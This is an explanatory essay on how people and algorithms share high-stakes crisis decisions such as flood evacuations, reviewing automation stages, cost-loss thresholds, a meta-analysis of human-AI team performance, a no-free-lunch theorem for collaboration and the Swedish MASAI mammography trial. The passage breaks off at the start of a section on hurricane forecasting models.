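# Human-algorithm teams in high-stakes decisions, and which crisis tasks suit automation

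## How a crisis decision divides into tasks

A human-algorithm team is a person and an algorithm that both contribute to one decision, regardless of which makes the final choice. Such teams now work in many kinds of crisis. For example, a computer model projects a hurricane's track and a forecaster issues the warning. After a disaster, a program scans aerial photographs for collapsed roofs and a relief coordinator decides where to send crews. Algorithms here range from physical models of the tides to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A crisis is a severe threat to people or to the working of a society that forces somebody to act before the facts are known.

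Researchers more often write of "human-AI teams", and they use the term loosely. It can mean a person and a face-recognition system that control entry to a building, or two people and an AI on a reconnaissance flight. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. Published definitions often also require shared goals, mutual communication and trust. A flood model has no goals to share, so the broader definition omits those requirements and is based only on which part of the work each member does.

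A decision task is one separable part of a decision, such as estimating a risk, choosing a response or explaining the choice. Automating a task means letting an algorithm complete it without a person acting on each case. For example, a town can automate its river readings and still leave every evacuation order to its mayor.

### The four stages

The usual way of dividing a decision into tasks comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

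For example, a storm might threaten a coastal town where some 3,000 people live in a low district behind the sea wall. The town's emergency manager, the official who coordinates disaster planning and response, must advise the mayor tonight on whether to order them out. Gathering information means reading the tide gauges, weather feeds and road cameras, and taking calls from residents. Analysis turns this information into estimates of how likely the sea is to top the wall, when it would do so, and how long the district needs to empty. The mayor then chooses whether to order everyone out, advise people to leave, clear only the nearest streets, or wait for the next forecast. Carrying out an evacuation means sending the alert, opening shelters, driving buses and knocking on the doors of people who have not answered.

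Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Parasuraman and his colleagues used a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Further up, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one step higher it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the top, it acts and ignores the person. The town might run its gauges near the top of the scale and its evacuation orders near the bottom. Where there are only seconds to act, engineers have put the whole chain at the top. For example, Japan's earthquake warning system cuts power to high-speed trains when sensors register the first tremor, because no dispatcher could react in time.

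Products on sale today follow a similar division. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI products for alerts, protective decisions and evacuation. AI is concentrated in detecting triggers, modelling hazards and traffic, drafting messages and planning routes. Fixed rules or humans still do most of the work of delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people. Fixed rules are a form of automation too. When an official presses one button and a system sends 3,000 text messages, nobody handles each message individually, and the system does not need machine learning. The last stage therefore includes some of the most automated work in an evacuation and some of the least, such as persuading a frightened 90-year-old man to get on a bus.

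The stages also overlap. Whoever decides which streets the flood model covers and at what water level the screen turns red shapes the decision long before it reaches the mayor. Jensen and colleagues observed a similar effect in the market for these tools. Monitoring and information-sharing tools provide input to nearly every other task, so an office that picks one limits its later choices to compatible tools.

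### Prediction and value in the choice to evacuate

Choosing an action depends on a prediction and a value judgement. The prediction here is the chance of a flood. By morning the town will know whether the sea came over the wall, and it can score the forecast against that fact, which is called the ground truth. The value judgement is a choice about what matters and how much, and no later fact can prove it right or wrong.

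A small piece of arithmetic, which meteorologists know as the cost-loss model, shows where each one enters. Let p be the probability of the flood, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting avoids if the flood comes. Evacuating costs C whatever the sea does. Staying costs L if the flood comes and nothing if it does not, which makes p × L on average. Evacuating is the cheaper course when C is less than p × L, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

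act if p > C/L

The action threshold is the probability above which one acts. It equals C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. Suppose an evacuation costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $40 million. The threshold is then 2/40, or 5%. If the forecast gives an 8% chance of flooding, evacuation is justified under this rule because staying carries an expected loss of $3.2 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of evacuating.

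A councillor might object that the 2 million covers buses and shelters but leaves out most of what the evacuation does to people. Shops lose a weekend's trade, hourly workers lose their pay, and nursing home residents have a hard night. She values the disruption at 4 million, which raises the threshold to 10%, so with the same 8% forecast people would stay. She and the manager both accept the forecast. A better flood model would settle their dispute only if it moved the probability below 5% or above 10%, where both would reach the same conclusion.

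The threshold also implies how many unnecessary evacuations are acceptable for each necessary one, and many people have firmer views on that ratio than on a percentage. An unnecessary evacuation wastes 2 million. A missed one costs 40 million but saves the 2 million the town would have spent on evacuating, so its net cost is 38 million, nineteen times as much. Adopting a 5% threshold therefore means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one. At 10%, the figure is nine.

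L counts only the loss that evacuation would prevent, so it excludes damage to houses that will flood whether or not people leave. If a quarter of the residents would ignore the order and L falls to 30 million, the threshold at the original cost rises to about 6.7%. The probability must also be calibrated, so that floods follow about eight in every hundred forecasts of 8%. The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but a manager can often wait six hours for a better forecast, at the risk that the coast road closes in the meantime.

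C and L both combine questions of fact with value judgements, so it would be wrong to leave all monetary amounts to politicians and all probabilities to an algorithm. An algorithm could help estimate how many residents will comply and how many frail patients the move itself may harm, which are questions of fact. How much a risk to life weighs against lost wages, and whose losses count for more, are value judgements.

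People can make a value judgement before the storm. A council can debate the threshold in spring, vote for 5%, and let a program apply it in autumn. Aid agencies use a similar approach in forecast-based financing, agreeing in advance on a forecast level that releases relief money. This allows an open debate without the pressure of an emergency, and the same rule applies to rich and poor districts. But the threshold rests on assumptions made in spring. If the only bridge is under repair in October, C has changed, and somebody has to notice that and have the power to reopen the decision.

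### What makes a pattern learnable

An algorithm that learns from data estimates the probability best when it has many similar past cases and the patterns in them are stable over time. It also needs prompt ground truth, meaning evidence soon after each prediction of whether the prediction was correct, and an agreed measure of success, which defines what the algorithm should improve.

Human expertise has much the same requirements. Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly. After years of trying to find out where they disagreed, they concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that one can trust a skilled person's intuition when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet those conditions,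 unlike stock pickers and long-range political forecasters. Kahneman and Klein warned that feeling confident is a poor sign that the conditions hold. They also accepted that a statistical formula can beat an expert when cues are weak but real, because it picks up faint regularities and applies them consistently.

Rare crises make all of these conditions harder to meet, starting with the number of cases. Suppose the flood model gave an 8% chance of flooding for each of a hundred storms. If the model is right, about eight floods should have followed, though anything from five to eleven would be common by chance. If the true risk was only 4%, below the 5% threshold, the usual range would be two to six. A record of five or six floods fits both possibilities, and a town that faces two such storms a year would need fifty years to collect it. By then the town will have new housing and a higher wall,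 and the sea will be higher, so the early storms will no longer be similar cases.

Ground truth can also be missing, sometimes because of the response itself. If the district is evacuated and then floods, nobody learns how many people would have drowned, so L remains a guess. People can also disagree about the measure of success. If no one dies in an evacuation, traffic flows freely and the streets stay dry, the manager may call it a success and the shopkeepers a false alarm, even though both have the facts right. In a wholly new kind of crisis, the relevant data may not exist yet. In early 2020, there were no data on how the people of a modern city behave in the third month of a lockdown.

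None of this favours human decision-makers as such. An emergency manager who has ordered one evacuation in a career lacks practice and feedback, just as a program lacks data. Algorithms also need not fail in novel events, because a novel event contains many familiar tasks. The same physics governs water in a record storm and an ordinary one, and a flood model can use data from gauges along a thousand miles of coast even if the town at risk has never flooded. Each task has to be checked against the conditions separately. In the same storm, the forecast of the water level may meet them while the forecast of how residents will respond to a midnight evacuation order does not.

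### Terms for how teams succeed and fail

Studies of human-algorithm teams share a small vocabulary, which a second example illustrates. The night before a flood, a program screens 1,000 streets and flags those it expects to go under water. The manager looks at the flags and decides which streets to clear.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | The team does better than the better of its two members working alone | On a test set of 100 streets the manager alone is right about 80, the program alone about 88, and the two together about 92 |
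| Augmentation | The team does better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the algorithm alone | The same two together are right about 85 |
| Over-reliance (often "automation bias") | Following the algorithm when it is wrong | The manager clears a street because of a flag, and it stays dry |
| Under-reliance (often "algorithm aversion") | Rejecting the algorithm when it is right | The manager overrules a flag, and the street floods with people in it |
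| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that the program detects | 50 streets flood and the program had flagged 40 of them: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that the program correctly leaves alone | 950 streets stay dry and the program had left 855 of them unflagged: 90% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that turn out to be real cases | The program raised 135 flags and 40 of those streets flooded: 30% |

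Positive predictive value falls sharply when real cases are rare, even if a program's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a weaker storm floods only 5 of the 1,000 streets, the same program, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, catches 4 of them but also flags about 100 of the 995 dry streets. Only about 4% of its alerts are real, compared with 30% in the first storm. If clearing a street costs a twentieth of the loss it avoids, the action threshold is again 5%, so a flag justifies clearing a street in the first storm but not in the second. A buyer therefore needs to know how common the event is, as well as the program's sensitivity and specificity, to judge whether an alert is worth acting on.

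Observers apply the labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" in hindsight. A manager who evacuates a street that stays dry because an algorithm flagged it may have had no reason to doubt the flag, and may have acted correctly if the threshold for evacuation was 5%. To show that someone relied too much on an algorithm, researchers have to examine how people treat its right and wrong advice over many cases, and what else they knew at the time. Every term in the table also assumes there is a correct answer to compare against. Researchers can therefore measure synergy in judging which streets will flood, but not in the same way in deciding whether a weekend's disruption should count for 2 million dollars or 4 million.

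### Two ways of sorting tasks

Two 2026 studies offer general schemes for deciding which tasks to give to AI. Neither deals with crises, but both are useful for comparison.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June by MIT CISR, a research centre for business information systems, presents the simpler framework. It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine large companies and sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to undo). It recommends automating "routine" decisions, which are low in both. For "consequential" decisions, which have low ambiguity but high risk, AI may act within set limits while people watch for exceptions and a named person owns the risk. "Exploratory" decisions, which have high ambiguity but low risk, are good for experiment. "Strategic" decisions are high in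 both, and people should lead them with AI in support.

An evacuation contains all four kinds of task. Logging which buses have fuel is routine. Sending the order to every phone in the right zone and none outside it is consequential. Inventing scenarios for next year's exercise is exploratory, and deciding to evacuate is strategic. Some of the business remedies transfer poorly to a crisis, though. The briefing's main example, the telecommunications company One New Zealand, tests its AI agents on small groups of customers before extending them to everyone. A town can't test an evacuation order on a small group of residents as the storm comes in, so it can only rehearse.

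MIT CISR's definition of ambiguity also combines two conditions that call for different treatment. In the first, there is too little data to determine the answer, and more gauges or a better model will help. In the second, people weigh the outcomes differently, as the manager and the councillor did while agreeing on the 8%, and more data will not reduce the ambiguity.

The second scheme starts from what AI can technically do. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (first circulated December 2025, revised August 2026), Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK civil service job advertisements. Eight AI models then estimated each task's "exposure", meaning how much of it current AI could perform. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together accounted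 for 4.0%. This is good evidence for dividing work by task rather than asking whether AI can do an emergency manager's whole job.

Ledingham and colleagues sort roles by their average exposure and by how much exposure varies across their tasks. Roles with high, even exposure are candidates for replacement, while those with high but uneven exposure are candidates for redesign around the tasks that remain. Roles with low average exposure but a few highly exposed tasks suit targeted automation, and roles with low exposure throughout will change little. An emergency manager who both writes grant reports and calms town meetings presumably has one of the uneven roles.

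When the same researchers asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles, its proposals cut administration from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time and raised checking and assurance work from 8.7% to 14.5%. No department carried out these proposals, but they illustrate how handing over a task tends to create the new task of checking the result.

The civil service scheme leaves out more than the business one. Its exposure measure doesn't account for what happens if the AI gets the task wrong, and Ledingham and colleagues acknowledge that legal and accountability requirements keep organisations from letting AI do everything it could. Even if a language model writes a flawless evacuation order, only a legally authorised official can issue it. Residents will stay put unless they trust whoever tells them to leave. And where values are contested, as with the councillor's 4 million, people want somebody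 they can argue with and later vote out. A sorting of crisis tasks therefore has to consider authority, trust and contested values, which a score of technical capability doesn't measure.

### What emergency managers want from AI

The people who would use these systems have recently described what they want. In December 2025 the Markle Foundation, an American charity, launched AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) with RAND and Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. The initiative's main report, Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), appeared on 4 August and draws on two studies, one of practitioners' needs and one of the products on the market.

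*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Emergency managers most often named public information and warning as the function that matters most for saving lives. The work that wears them down is situational awareness, or keeping track of what is happening from many scattered sources. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official. Participants identified 40 uses for AI. They most often put situational awareness at the top, especially forecasting a disaster's effects and summarising incoming information. Planning came up about half as often.

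Of the four stages, participants mostly wanted help with gathering and analysis. A few of the 40 uses come close to making the choice itself, such as having AI compare the written plan with the latest reports and identify when the plan calls for action. For warnings, participants imagined AI drafting, shortening and translating messages, and one city is building dispatch software that sends notifications automatically once a person has approved them. Many hoped above all for relief from paperwork. One state official already uses a language model to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations, which now takes hours instead of several days.

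They worry about accuracy, privacy and the slow loss of human knowledge and judgement. Some fear that junior staff will not catch a language model's mistakes, and some staff already use such models through personal accounts because their employer has issued no guidance. Greenberg and Anderson's guiding principles include "human-in-the-loop", which means that AI supports human judgement and public officials stay accountable for decisions based on its output. Their example is an experienced planner who checks a language model's review of an emergency plan, but not every town has such a planner. By the figures they cite, more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff at all. With so few staff, these agencies most need the extra capacity but are the least able to check the AI's output.

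This was a set of conversations rather than a poll, and the initiative that convened them exists to spread the use of AI in the field, so enthusiasts may well have been more likely to attend. The preference for help with information over help with decisions is still believable, because it matches how participants said they spend their time.

The available products match their wishes in part. Jensen and colleagues found 1,179 products from 717 companies. About 53% are for disaster response, 36% for recovery and only 12% for preparedness. More than three-quarters of the response products deal with situational awareness or incident coordination. Few products help separate organisations work together, and few are for survivors. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a storm may well cut. Participants in the Greenberg and Anderson workshops were asked how they would choose among such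 products. They mentioned performance most often, including whether a product had worked in the real world or only in simulations. The RAND team worked almost entirely from public information, much of it from the vendors, and could not observe how any of the products performs.

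## What 106 experiments found about combining people and algorithms

The emergency managers in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops mostly wanted algorithms to inform people, who would then decide. Researchers have tested that arrangement many times in the laboratory. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together did a task. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria, and these reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tried several versions of a team, giving 370 separate results, or effect sizes. The tasks ranged from classifying images and diagnosing patients to writing code. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output.

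### Better than the person, worse than the better member

One experiment might score the percentage of images a team gets right and another the error in a forecast of house prices. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The full formula for g also adds a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the team scored five points higher than the baseline.

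A test for synergy has to compare the team with whichever did better alone, the person or the algorithm. On that comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average g of −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. With the ten-point spread, the average team would score 2.3 points below its better member. Judged only by the measured outcome, using the better member alone would have worked better on average.

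Human-algorithm teams outperformed people working alone by an average g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points on the same spread. The teams therefore usually achieved augmentation but not synergy. An office that only compares its staff with and without a new tool will see the gain, but it won't learn whether the algorithm would have done better alone.

Journals may prefer to publish experiments in which the team wins, which would inflate both averages. The preprint of the same paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), reports statistical tests that showed no sign of this bias in the synergy results. The tests did show signs of it in the augmentation results, so the true figure may be lower than 0.64.

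The results also vary widely. In 140 of the 315 results on decision accuracy (44%), the team outperformed its better member, and in 175 it did worse. The average of −0.23 predicts poorly how any particular team will perform, and the differences between teams are more useful.

### Which teams gained

Team performance depended most on whether the person or the algorithm was better at the task alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed both, with a g of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the algorithm was better, the team did worse than the algorithm alone, with a g of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). About two-thirds of the results came from tasks where the algorithm was better, which largely explains why the overall average is negative.

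Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface, participant pool and algorithm accuracy in two tasks. In one, people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. The algorithm alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, little better than chance. Together they reached 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the algorithm alone. In the other task, people had to identify birds in photographs. The algorithm again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the team 90%.

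Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the algorithm. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the algorithm's answers to reject. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

Results also varied by type of task. The average g was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) for decisions, where participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, and 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) for creative tasks, where they made something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant. However, the creative estimate rests on only 34 results and its interval includes zero, so a gain on those tasks is likely but not established. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release on the study, gives classifying deepfakes and forecasting demand as examples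 of decisions, and summarising social media posts as an example of creation. By this division, drafting an evacuation message is a creative task and choosing whether to send it is a decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams because it combines parts that need insight or knowledge, which people do better, with routine parts that an algorithm can do at least as well as a person. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the algorithm each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

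Designers often try to improve results by showing people the reasons for an algorithm's answer or the algorithm's confidence level, but neither made a significant difference. The average g was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without.

### A hundred yes-or-no cases

A small example shows why it is hard for a person to improve on a more accurate algorithm. A manager and a program each judge whether 100 streets will flood. The manager errs on 20 streets and the program on 10, and they both err on 4 of the same streets. That leaves four groups:

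| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Manager wrong** | 16 | 4 |

Each question has only two answers, so the manager and the algorithm agree whenever both are wrong. The manager therefore has no reason to look again at the 4 streets they both get wrong, or at the 74 they both get right. They disagree on the other 22, and if she settles k of those correctly, the team is right on 74 + k streets.

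If she always trusts herself, k is 6 and the team gets 80 streets right, the same as she would alone. If she tosses a coin, k is about 11 and the total is about 85. If she always follows the program, k is 16 and the total is 90. To beat the program, she must settle at least 17 of the 22 disagreements correctly, or 77%. The most the team can get right is 96, if she settles all 22 correctly.

She improves on the program only if she corrects more of its errors than she overrules correct answers. There are only 6 errors she could correct and 16 correct answers she could wrongly overrule. If she corrects 4 of the 6, she can overrule no more than 3 of the 16. If she ends up with 85 streets right, she would have good reason to feel that the program had helped her, since she used to get 80, but she would still get five fewer right than the program alone.

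If the manager erred on 10 streets and the program on 20, she would still need to get 17 of the 22 disputed streets right to beat the better member, but she would now get 16 by keeping to her own opinion. An able manager who changes her mind only when the program's answer helps her notice a mistake starts with 90 streets right and has a good chance of improving on that. The weaker manager starts with 80 and has to correctly change her mind on at least 10 of the disputed streets to match the program. This may partly explain why the experiments found gains when the person was the better member and losses when the algorithm was.

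Counting correct answers treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in a crisis. Suppose that 2 of the program's 10 errors are missed floods and 8 are false alarms. The manager corrects both misses but also evacuates 5 streets that the program had correctly called dry, so the team's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The earlier 5% threshold implies that a missed flood is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary evacuation. On that scale, the program's errors add up to 2 × 19 + 8 = 46 units of harm, while the team's add up to 8 + 5 = 13, less than a third as much.

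A referee raised this problem with an early draft, according to Nature Human Behaviour's public *Peer Review Information* file. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, severe errors, and that average performance does not capture the benefit of guarding against them. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that researchers should score teams by how severe their errors are as well as how often they occur. The referee's argument is a good reason not to remove people from decisions because of an average result, but it is not evidence that people catch the rare errors, as the example assumed they do.

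### Why confidence does not settle the disagreements

The manager could settle the 22 disagreements by comparing confidence, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of this kind is guaranteed to work. This includes rules that seem sensible, such as siding with the program when it gives a street a 90% chance of flooding and she is only mildly inclined to call it dry.

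Peng and colleagues assume that every member of the team gives a calibrated probability for each case. A member working alone answers yes if that probability is above 50% and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into one yes or no. It might average them, take a majority vote, or follow the member whose probability is furthest from 50%. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the team's *least* accurate member, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. According to the theorem, a rule can be reliable only if it follows the same member every time, except when another member is completely certain.

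It may seem odd that two well-calibrated forecasts could make each other worse. The following 100 streets, invented for the purpose, show how it happens:

| Manager's estimate | Program's estimate | Streets | Streets that flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 45 | 10 |

Both members are calibrated. The manager gives a 90% chance of flooding to 50 streets, of which 45 flood, and a 20% chance to the other 50, of which 10 flood. The same is true of the program. Each alone is right about 85 streets. They disagree about ten, where one gives 90% and the other 20%. Following the more confident member means predicting a flood, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. Averaging gives 55%, which also predicts a flood. All ten streets stay dry, so under either rule the team gets 80 streets right, fewer than either member alone.

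Calibration describes all the streets to which the manager gives 90% as a group. It doesn't determine how accurate her 90% is on the few where the program disagrees with her. The general proof relies on the same gap. For any rule that does not always follow the same member, Peng and colleagues construct cases for each member in which the rule is mistaken when it departs from that member. They then combine these cases into a single setting where the rule does worse than every member.

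The exception for certainty suggests a workable division of roles, in which one member makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. If a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, nothing the others know can change it, so following that member is always safe, which is not guaranteed at a probability of 95%.

Guarantees are also possible if the members' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that the majority vote of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, is more accurate than any one juror. But if a manager and a program rely on the same tide gauge, their errors are not independent. The remaining option is to learn from a record of both members' answers and the outcomes. In the invented town, such a record would soon show that disputed streets stay dry, and a manager who applied this would get 90 streets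 right.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how often averaging fails, so averaging may work well in most real settings. It also covers only rules that use nothing but the members' probabilities, whereas a manager can drive to the street and look at the drain. The theorem therefore does not explain why the average team in the experiments fell short, but it does explain why a person who knows how confident she and the program are may still not know which to believe.

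### What the experiments left out

Participants in most of the 106 experiments had no chance to build up such a record. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see how much participants could have learned. Their reanalysis circulated in December 2025 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answer after each case.

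Without feedback, the average g for synergy was −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00). With feedback, it was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). The estimated difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), so the evidence for a difference is weak. The evidence was stronger in experiments that also explained the algorithm's answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), although that estimate is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the algorithm is trustworthy. This might be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis.

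None of the papers tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the result held, though, when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time. In three experiments with data on every case, participants came to follow a more accurate algorithm over time when they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

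This is only partly encouraging for crises. A radiologist can learn from thousands of past scans with known diagnoses, and a flood forecaster can practise on old storms. Officials who order evacuations get far less feedback, though rehearsing with past cases could give them some.

The stakes in the laboratory were also mostly low. A participant who misjudges a hotel review loses a small bonus at most. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and participants may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Some of the experiments involved doctors, but diagnosing test images is different from treating a patient who may die.

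The algorithms are also old. The search ended in June 2023, so none of the experiments used the language models on sale today. The average loss came mainly from the older work: g was −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but close to zero for 2022 and slightly positive for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see possible signs of progress in these figures, though the intervals for 2022 and 2023 include zero. The average g was −0.59 for teams that used simple statistical models, but only −0.02 for those that used deep learning, the kind of neural network behind most recent AI.

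That trend may not extend to current models. A stronger algorithm more often outperforms its human partner, and teams lost most when the algorithm was the better of the two. But a team with a stronger algorithm could still make fewer errors than any team in the 106 experiments. If an algorithm is right 97% of the time alone and its team is right 95% of the time, the team lacks synergy but may still be a great improvement for the people it serves.

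### Dividing the cases beforehand

In nearly all these experiments, the algorithm advised on every case and the person made the final decision. The alternative is to divide the work in advance, so that each case or part of a case goes to whichever of the two handles it better.

Suppose the program errs on 3 of 80 old streets with long flood records and 7 of 20 newly built ones, while the manager errs on 17 of the old streets and 3 of the new. The program still errs on 10 streets overall and the manager on 20. If the program judges the old streets and the manager judges the new ones, they make 6 errors in total. The manager judges only 20 streets and never has to decide whether to believe the program. But someone must know in advance where the program is weak, which requires the same kind of record as Peng and colleagues' theorem.

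Only three of the 106 experiments set beforehand how people and algorithms would divide the work. Their average g was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing work this way helps or hurts. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three, including an image-classification experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023). In that experiment, a model passed a picture to a person when it estimated that the person was more likely than the model to get it right, and classified the rest itself. The team was 84% accurate, against 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone.

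The other experiments split the work on each case between people and an algorithm. In Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists corrected the features that an algorithm used to assess patients, and the algorithm then made the final assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the algorithm alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In Lai and colleagues (2022), people edited summaries written by an algorithm. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the algorithm alone and 5.8 for people alone, so dividing the work evidently doesn't help when the weaker writer produces the first draft.

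Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless regard division as one of the more promising directions. The much larger test of it comes from medicine.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, an algorithm gave every scan a risk score. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A radiologist still read every scan, while the algorithm decided which ones needed a second reader.

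Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or the standard one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That would mean roughly 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, a cut of 45%. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports a measured reduction in reading work of 44.2%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the algorithm and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (9% to 51%), with no significant rise in false positives.

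A screening procedure can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was the interval cancer rate. This rate counts cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the algorithm and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

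The researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. They succeeded, because the top of the confidence interval corresponds to a rise of 18%. The confidence interval also includes no change, so they did not show that the rate fell, and the claim that the algorithm prevents interval cancers needs more evidence. Halving the number of readings did not lead to a large increase in missed cancers, which is a strong result for a profession that is short of staff.

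Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. In this trial, sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Most of the rise comes from the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may be ones that a later round would have caught. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, describes overdiagnosis as the less likely explanation, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later rounds should make this clearer. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told The ASCO Post that further rounds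 and the cost of the procedure still need study.

MASAI had no group in which the algorithm worked alone, so it can't show synergy. The review of ten years of mammography studies also covers ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that did test the algorithm alone. One radiologist with an algorithm found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9% more). The algorithm alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The combination found more cancers than the algorithm alone, but the intervals overlap, and leaving out the radiologist is a real possibility if only detection matters.

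MASAI also combined dividing the work with giving advice. The algorithm sorted the scans and, according to Lund University, where the trial is based, marked suspicious areas on them. Advice alone can raise detection. In AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, single radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with an algorithm's help and 5.01 without it. MASAI had no group of radiologists who read sorted scans without marks, so its results can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks.

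## Forecasting hurricanes and floods

Every hurricane season, forecasters can be compared with the algorithms they use. The Swedish trial could not show whether radiologists improved on the algorithm, because the algorithm never worked alone. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami forecasts its position and maximum wind every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Specialists study the output of a dozen or more computer models and write one official forecast. After the season, the centre measures the errors in the official forecast and in each model's forecast. Since 2025, those models have included AI models.

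### How a learned model makes a forecast

A traditional weather model uses physical laws to predict the weather. It starts with the current temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, as measured by satellites and aircraft. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes, applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast.

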